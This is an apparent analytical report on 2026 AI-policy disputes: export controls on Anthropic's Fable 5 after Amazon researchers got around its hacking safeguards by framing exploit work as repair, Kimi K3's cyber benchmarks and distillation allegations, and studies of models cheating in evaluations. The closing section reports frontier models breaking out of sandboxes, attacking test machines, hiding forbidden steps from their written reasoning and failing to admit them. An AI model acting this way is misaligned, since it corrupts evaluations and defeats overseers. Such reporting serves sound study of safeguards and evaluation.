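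The two accounts agree that Anthropic considered the finding minor and did not take the model down when officials asked. Politico's sources said that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. So the administration was right that Anthropic had declined to pull it. The administration's claim that Anthropic also refused to repair the model rests on officials' accounts of private calls, and Anthropic's side denies it. The two sides also disagree about when the calls began. An official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company, while a source at Anthropic said the 90-minute demand came at 1 pm with no details of the threat.

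Anthropic's phrase "verbal evidence" refers only to what the government had provided. In the same statement, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic had apparently seen Amazon's work, but not the government's reasons for thinking it dangerous.

Officials had other grievances. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked, according to a source close to it. The NSA was pushing for export controls before Fable came out.

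Albergotti's source said that suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the reason for the controls, but Anthropic said that the White House never raised this in their talks about Fable. This makes it less likely that the jailbreak alone explains the letter, though it isn't evidence about the jailbreak itself.

### What Amazon's researchers did

The most detailed public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. Anthropic sent it to her and asked for her opinion, so she was not a neutral reviewer, although she also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department.

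In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris regarded all this as defensive work that any good model should do.

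Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how a flaw could be exploited, a detail the company's first statement left out. Such code can be almost the same as a script that tests a repair, since a natural way to check a repair is to try the attack again. That may be part of why Moussouris saw the work as routine maintenance while officials considered it a threat.

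It also means the safeguards probably did fail at something. In early July Anthropic published a list of what they were supposed to block. It classed repairing simple or known flaws as a harmless use and developing exploits as a high-risk one. Anthropic called the case borderline and the work routine. Whether the failure mattered depends on what users could already do without it.

### Could other models do the same?

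A jailbreak is dangerous to the extent that it lets people do harm they could not otherwise do. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that has been on sale for months, getting it from Fable adds very little danger.

Anthropic tested this by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. It found that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It named eight models that could reproduce the single exploit demonstration: those three, GPT-5.4, and four older or smaller Claude models, down to Haiku 4.5.

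This claim comes from a vendor, but it is fairly strong because these models were all widely available, and anyone with the same code could easily have exposed a false claim. Export controls on Anthropic did nothing to prevent a foreign attacker from using Kimi.

Anthropic did not say how often each model succeeded. Suppose Fable writes the demonstration nine times out of ten and a small model manages it once in 50 attempts. Both models could do it, but the small one would need 114 attempts to have the same 90% chance of success that Fable has in one. This is a modest obstacle if attempts are cheap and the attacker can tell which one worked, but a bigger one for someone who can't recognise a working exploit.

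A larger problem is that the tasks were too easy. Every model passed the exploit test, so it could not distinguish a Mythos-level model from an ordinary one, much as the easy mathematics contests could not separate V4 Pro from its American rivals. The test showed that the jailbreak had produced nothing special in Amazon's report, but not what would happen if someone used the same approach on a flaw that only Mythos can find. According to Fox Business, the administration's side said the workaround opened up the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Nothing in the public descriptions of Amazon's report supports that claim, but Anthropic's comparison doesn't rule it out.

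A better experiment would test the jailbreak on hard tasks, such as writing the Firefox exploits that Mythos Preview could write and Opus 4.6 almost never could. It would compare the jailbroken Fable with Mythos 5 without safeguards and an older Opus model. The officials' alarm would look justified if Fable did about as well as Mythos, while Anthropic's view would look justified if Fable did no better than Opus or kept refusing. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a test like this.

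### Who checked the comparison

Outsiders could run all eight models, but they did not have Amazon's report or the code with the planted flaws. Because of the shutdown, they also could not run Fable itself between 12 June and 1 July, when the argument was at its height and people wanted to check a claim about the model.

Many security professionals objected to the controls. SC Media reports that more than 100 people signed a 14 June open letter, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift them. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could do the kind of work described in the jailbreak reports. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*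 adds that they found Fable's safeguards unusually oversensitive.

Many of the signatories had experience with these models from work. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper, so they could not confirm Anthropic's comparison. The letter was probably right that Amazon's researchers had found nothing unique, but it went too far in saying that the models had no unusual capabilities. That same month, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, was ahead of the trend in exploit development.

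No outside group seems to have published a replication. Ten attempts at the exploit by each of the eight models would have cost only about $800, based on the average of roughly $10 for UK AISI's long hacking attempts. Amazon might already have had a partial answer, because its researchers had tested an Opus model alongside Fable, but Moussouris does not say how the models compared.

### Ability, safeguards and severity

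Much of the argument mixed up the model's ability, the overall strength of its safeguards, and the severity of one particular jailbreak.

The model's ability was largely undisputed. Fable and Mythos 5 have the same underlying skills, and Anthropic itself writes that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Starting from that ability, Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. This reasoning explains why officials worried more about Fable than about GPT-5.5, but it assumes that Amazon's jailbreak gave access to the abilities above that bar.

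The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* put the government's case more carefully. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if those safeguards were easy to get around, Fable could pose a risk serious enough to justify intervention. This argument is sound, and the question then is how strong the safeguards were.

UK AISI had tested the launch version of the safeguards. SC Media reports that within a few hours the institute had developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days it had extended the method to malicious actions that took several steps, but did not get the model to complete a long malicious task. UK AISI called these interim results from a short testing window. It warned that the time taken did not measure how robust Fable was compared with other models, because it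 had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

As described, UK AISI's finding seems at least as serious as Amazon's, since it covered exploitation directly and worked over several steps. Anthropic had reported it publicly in Fable's system card, yet officials acted after Amazon's call. The finding also seems to conflict with Anthropic's 12 June statement that nobody had disclosed even a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Anthropic may have meant only reports received after the launch, or it may have considered UK AISI's results harmless.

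Anthropic emphasised the general strength of the safeguards, citing thousands of hours of testing in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how serious a particular gap is once somebody has found it.

The design of Fable's safeguards explains how a jailbreak can be real and still harmless. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block risky requests. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. A user who gets around the classifiers may therefore get help only with requests in that margin, and none of the help that Anthropic most wanted to prevent. Anthropic said that Amazon's finding fell within the margin.

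### A scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of hacking-related jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered the fuller draft in early July. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The right-hand column shows how Amazon's finding rates on each, based on the public descriptions.

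| Criterion | Amazon's jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero if Anthropic's comparison holds; high if it opened up the model's full abilities |
| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | More than one flaw, in both existing and new code; otherwise unknown |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Middling, with a simple request followed by several manual steps |
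| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | High, because it was simple and the press described it within days |

An assessor adds up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy to find it is. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would therefore get level 0. If the capability gain were even slightly above zero, the finding's high discoverability would add to its score.

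Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score zero. Using the scale therefore requires someone to keep testing rival models, including open ones, to know what attackers can already do. Outsiders with public access can do much of this testing, provided they know what the jailbreak produced.

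The scale would not have ended the dispute on 12 June, because Anthropic would have scored capability gain at zero and the officials would have scored it much higher. The scale would have narrowed the disagreement to a number that an experiment could settle, but someone would still have had to run it. The developer has an interest in a low score, but under the draft an assessor can only raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix is likely soon.

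*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, had proposed a way to fill that gap while Fable was still offline. CAISI and the NSA would run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. CNAS's four criteria overlap with Anthropic's. One is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for only a single answer, through a whole conversation or during a long autonomous task. Anthropic's draft does not score depth separately, although depth was the main limit on UK AISI's jailbreak.

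### Who assessed the risk for the government

Anthropic says the US government took part in testing Fable's safeguards before the release, but it did not name the agency in its first statement. During the shutdown, CAISI tested both the original safeguards and an improved version. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards "are extraordinarily strong".

That sentence is Anthropic's claim about a government finding, and it gives no success rates, number of attempts or description of the method. CAISI seems to have published nothing about Fable 5, which is consistent with the reports that it had to stop publishing its findings. Readers have only Anthropic's summary to judge how well Fable's safeguards held up.

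If the summary is accurate, CAISI considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, which weakens the case for the order. The order could still be justified, because strong safeguards can have one dangerous gap.

In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler about the letter. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a representative asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He did not say that CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before the letter went out, and the White House official who claimed "proof" had cited the NSA. Whoever did the evaluation had about a day, because Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday afternoon.

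Kessler also confirmed there had been no interagency review. Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but Kessler said these letters did not need their formal approval. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but had never issued one so broad. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

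Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, accepted that restrictions on a frontier model might sometimes be justified, but objected to the lack of a transparent process with consistent standards. He also suspected that hostility towards Anthropic had played a part. A letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) called the order a significant new use of export-control powers and raised questions about what it meant for other AI companies.

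There were reasonable grounds for acting fast, but they support a pause of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks. The warning came from a company that had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had little reason to exaggerate a flaw in Anthropic's model. Anthropic itself had spent two months warning publicly about how dangerous this kind of model was. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, keeping Fable on sale during testing would have given attackers more time to use it. But Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and the government could have checked that claim over the weekend.

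### What changed before Fable returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often, so Moussouris was right that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders, although she was wrong that the behaviour could not be fixed. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit, so for the flaws in Amazon's report, the fix may do little to hinder an attacker. It is valuable mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder targets, which nobody has publicly tested.

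Lutnick announced that the controls were ending in light of his department's evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong hands. The announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, doesn't explain how the department evaluated those risks. According to DW, Lutnick's letter listed commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively.

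Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised them help from its engineers and computing power for their tests. The June executive order had already asked developers to share such models voluntarily before release.

Outside researchers also benefited, because Anthropic set up a programme through which anyone can report a hacking-related jailbreak of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* explains that participants don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same technique to other affected companies. The programme is unpaid and covers only hacking, but a researcher who finds a jailbreak can test it on rival models and publish the comparison.

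## Kimi K3: testing the claim that China had caught up

The Beijing company Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Claude Fable 5 returned, and promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 is one of the largest open-weight models so far. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers preferred it to every leading American model, including Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in blind tests of front-end coding run by the evaluation company Arena. Front-end coding means building the parts of a website or app that users see.

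Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, objected that Axios had based this conclusion on Arena's ranking alone, and guessed that the model was about six months behind the best closed ones. An unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index put Kimi K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so by that measure it was about as good as observers should have expected by July.

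Few people could check the claim themselves. Within days, Moonshot stopped accepting new users because it was short of computing power, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Moonshot's published scores came from running the model at maximum effort, which thezvi says typically uses far more tokens than similar tests of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

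### What people wanted to do about it

David Sacks called the release "concerning". He complained in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

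Sacks's argument depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead was six months and approval delayed every American release by two, the United States would still be four months ahead. The delay would not grow with each model unless it also slowed work on the next one. But if the lead had already gone, any delay would put the United States behind.

Others used the launch to argue for their own causes. The Next Web's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”* reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy for scaring away talent, and that Gary Marcus called for a congressional investigation and cited a forecast that American spending on cloud infrastructure would be about eight times China's. According to thezvi, some people argue after every such release that America should sell China more chips. Others wanted American companies to remove their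 classifiers, arguing that an equally good model would soon be free to download.

The Trump administration took a harder line on Chinese companies. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would consider sanctions against foreign firms that stole American intellectual property and might put them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. He also said the government still supported open-source AI, as quoted in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026).

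### The joint assessment

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of two hacking tests. It came out on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before its weights were released.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It tests whether the model can exploit the flaws, not whether it can find them. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches: running the flawed code, crashing the program, reading and writing memory at will, redirecting what the program does next, and finally arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses.

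The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which UK AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview. The table combines the institutes' results with the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
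| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, so its 32% came entirely from the earlier stages. The American models gained full control in nearly half. Luck can't explain the difference, because if the tasks were independent and equally hard, the 95% interval for Kimi K3's success rate would extend only to about 9%.

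On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the most capable models. That came 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. Kimi K3 appears further behind when measured by the average number of steps completed. It averaged 17, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier.

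The institutes reported that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the best models but could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. Administrators of such networks had more reason to care about the second finding. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, led with the first and presented it as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI.

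The results were preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and they based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, whose 41 tasks all concern a single piece of software. They also did not test front-end coding, so Kimi K3 could be the best model in the world at building web pages despite these scores.

### A comparison with one side's safeguards off

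As CAISI had done for its report on GLM-5.2, the institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which required the companies' cooperation. The institutes did not need to disable Kimi K3's safeguards, because these did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

This is the right design for finding out whose models are best at hacking. But a policymaker worried about criminals needs to know what someone without privileged access can do with each model, and the institutes did not publish that comparison.

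By their figures, the best American model completed The Last Ones in seven out of ten attempts with its safeguards off, and Kimi K3 completed it in one out of ten. Roughly, then, a criminal would do better with Kimi K3 if the safeguards on the American model's public version stopped more than six out of seven such attacks. Fable 5's safeguards, at least, seem likely to do that, since UK AISI had spent two days trying to break them and had not got the model to complete a long malicious task.

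For the hardest exploits, however, even an unreliable jailbreak of an American model could be more useful to an attacker than Kimi K3, which did not gain full control of any target on ExploitBench. This also weakens the argument for removing the classifiers. In July 2026, the American models without safeguards could do things that no open-weight model in the assessment could, so removing the safeguards would have given attackers new capabilities.

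Kimi K3 was not unusual among open models in how readily it helped. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later withdraw the model or monitor everyone who uses it.

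### How many months behind?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the same month, estimates that open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure for October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its earlier estimates of the overall lag, which Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured again in December.

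| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability, average | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
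| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Part of the spread comes from task length. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On the cyber ranges, which require a long chain of steps, it only matched Opus 4.5. On one range, The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model at hacking in its day, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind there. UK AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

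Open models also lag further behind on private questions than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. As with V4 Pro, developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the private tests may be harder. Either would help explain why CAISI measured a longer lag than Epoch AI did that month.

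The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. As thezvi points out, China looks one day further behind every day that it doesn't release a model, then seems to catch up when it does. GLM-5.2 was four months behind when it came out in June. If no better open model had followed, the same comparison in September would have given seven months. People tend to measure the lag just after an impressive release, when it is shortest.

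These figures don't show when open models will match today's best closed ones, which may have improved quickly in the meantime. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't show whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the model scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

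The best open models are Chinese, but not all open models are. Raschka put Ergo, an American open-weight model that Amazon released in December, 177 days behind.

UK AISI thought the gap was closing, since it had measured a longer lag, six to ten months, through most of 2025. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a technology executive who said that what took ten months now takes four, "and soon there won't be a gap at all." But ten months is the longest lag in UK AISI's old range, and four is the shortest in its new one. Epoch AI's overall estimate of the lag rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, and its later figure for hacking is near the top of UK AISI's range. The lag has probably stayed between three and ten months, and the available estimates differ too much in method to show a steady trend.

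The open models look stronger than their lag suggests when price is taken into account. UK AISI calculated that a full 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro, although that helps little if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

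On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is common and often legitimate, but Kratsios alleged a large covert operation, with an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bans from export to China, and had used others in Thailand.

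Kratsios did not publish the information behind the claim. Moonshot did not respond, and the Chinese government has dismissed such accusations as baseless, according to DW. The public evidence was indirect:

- In February Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. That was before Fable existed, so it shows at most that Moonshot had copied earlier models.
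- Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, found this in a significant share of its answers. Training on older Claude models could cause it, and so could training on web pages that contain Claude's writing.
- Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's classifiers kept hacking advice out of the answers Moonshot collected. That fits the results, but so would a decision by Moonshot not to train its model to write exploits.

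The main objection is timing, because when Kimi K3 came out, Fable had been on sale for less than four days in June and for 15 days in July. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute considered it almost impossible to train such a strong model on Fable so quickly. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV wrote that Moonshot had been testing Kimi K3 internally by April or May.

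That rules out Fable as the source of most of Kimi K3's abilities, but Moonshot could have built the model first and used Fable's answers to refine it in the last few weeks. Kratsios's statement would then be true but explain little of the model's success. thezvi takes roughly this view, arguing that distillation from Claude, probably including Fable, clearly explains some of that success but nowhere near all of it. An analyst at the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DW that talent, infrastructure and resources deserved much of the credit.

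Outsiders with the weights can measure how often Kimi K3 identifies itself as Claude, but they can't see where Moonshot got its training data. Anthropic's account records would be better evidence of the data's source, but only Anthropic and anyone it shares them with can examine them.

### How officials used the evidence

The assessment came out two days after Bessent threatened sanctions and a day after Kratsios made his accusation, so it caused neither. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) concluded that the administration wanted to preserve open AI development while taking a hard line on China. That position was mostly about theft, so the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind at hacking did not conflict with it.

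Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the assessment in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (Khanna, 2026). He quoted its finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks, and mentioned a researcher's report that the model had escaped from a test environment. He left out how far it trailed the American models, and wrote instead that China might be only three to six months behind in general. He also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and how the department would measure the risks while the centre had no permanent director.

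OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the government to consider restricting open models built through unauthorised distillation, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. After Kimi K3's first week, Semafor argued that trying to enforce a ban on Chinese open models would be futile, and that it was better to prepare for powerful models that anyone can run without safeguards. UK AISI also treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get the same abilities.

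That time was short. In July no open model in the assessment could turn a known flaw in Chrome's V8 into full control of the target. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The model located the flaws using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

How much harm follows is still disputed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been an open model in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached that level and little had changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it.

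The government's main new restriction was on chips. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import, much as Kratsios alleged Moonshot had done in Thailand. Tom's Hardware links the rule to a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed.

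The case for closing that loophole doesn't depend on how far behind China is. Supporters can say that the rule protects a narrow lead if the lag is short, or that controls are working and should go further if it is long. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found a similar attitude in Washington. Several people said that America should get further ahead before slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far would be enough.

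The rule may well lengthen the lag. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips.

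## When models cheat or notice the test

A model's score can be misleading even when its developer switches off its safeguards for testers, as American companies did for the Kimi K3 comparison. The model may reach the goal by breaking the rules of the task, which makes it look more capable than it is. It may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently from how it would in real use.

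### How often models cheat

UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* on 21 July 2026, two days before the Kimi K3 assessment. Under the institute's definition, a model cheats when it takes an action that is against the rules or outside the task's scope to reach its goal by a shortcut the task should not allow.

A model in a hacking test is supposed to break into the target system, but it is cheating if it breaks into the machine that runs the test. The institute uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model intended to deceive anyone, and it had not prompted any of the models to cheat.

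All five models that Britain's safety institute examined tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from the institute's charts, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The intervals below treat those runs as independent.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
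| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11% to 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6% to 11% |

Mythos Preview probably cheats less than GPT-5.4 on these tasks, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. UK AISI saw no clear link between cheating and ability, and thinks that how a developer trains a model strongly affects how much it cheats. The OpenAI models mostly attacked systems outside the task or searched the internet for answers. The Claude models more often got around the restrictions of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which a test runs.

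The task matters too. The institute's starkest example came from a task that staff had misconfigured, leaving no honest way to solve it.

UK AISI looked for cheating by having another language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and actions, and mark anything that broke the rules. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They also tested it on cases of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many it missed. Because it misses some, the institute treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds.

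Asking the models was much less useful. They did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it adjusts how much it writes for each action. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some reasoning, but in 40% of cases it gave no sign of a forbidden action. In other runs, a model wrote about whether a step would be cheating, then took the step anyway.

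UK AISI's staff therefore also read transcripts by hand for every capability result they publish. To the best of their knowledge, none of those results include successful cheating, but they can't rule out cheating by a method that neither they nor the monitor recognised.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

At the rates in the table, cheating could have added at most 8 to 14 percentage points to a model's success rate, even if every attempt had worked and nobody had noticed. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is far more sensitive to cheating.

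METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol did not stand out in UK AISI's study.

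Under its standard rule, METR scores cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. The jump to more than 270 hours when the same attempts count as successes comes from the curve that METR fits to its results. In the formula given earlier for GPT-5, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*)ᵝ, where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the horizon. Each time the task length grows by a given factor, the odds therefore shrink by a fixed factor, and the horizon is the length at which the odds are 1 to 1.

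A hypothetical model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, which is odds of 9 to 1. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 43% of attempts, cheats in 32% and fails in 25%. If cheating counts as success, it passes 75% of the 16-hour tasks, or odds of 3 to 1, so making the tasks 16 times longer has cut the odds to a third. At the same rate, the odds would fall to 1 to 1 on tasks another 16 times longer, which puts the horizon at 256 hours. If cheating counts as failure, the model passes only 43% of the 16-hour tasks, which is less than half, so the horizon must be shorter than 16 hours.

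| Treatment of cheating attempts | Invented model: success on 16-hour tasks | Invented model: horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol: METR's estimate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 43% | about 12 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | 63% | about 40 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 75% | 256 hours | more than 270 hours |

The invented model never attempted a task longer than 16 hours, so the 256-hour figure comes entirely from extending the curve. METR was in much the same position, since its 270-hour figure is far above the 16 hours its tasks could reliably measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends up to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

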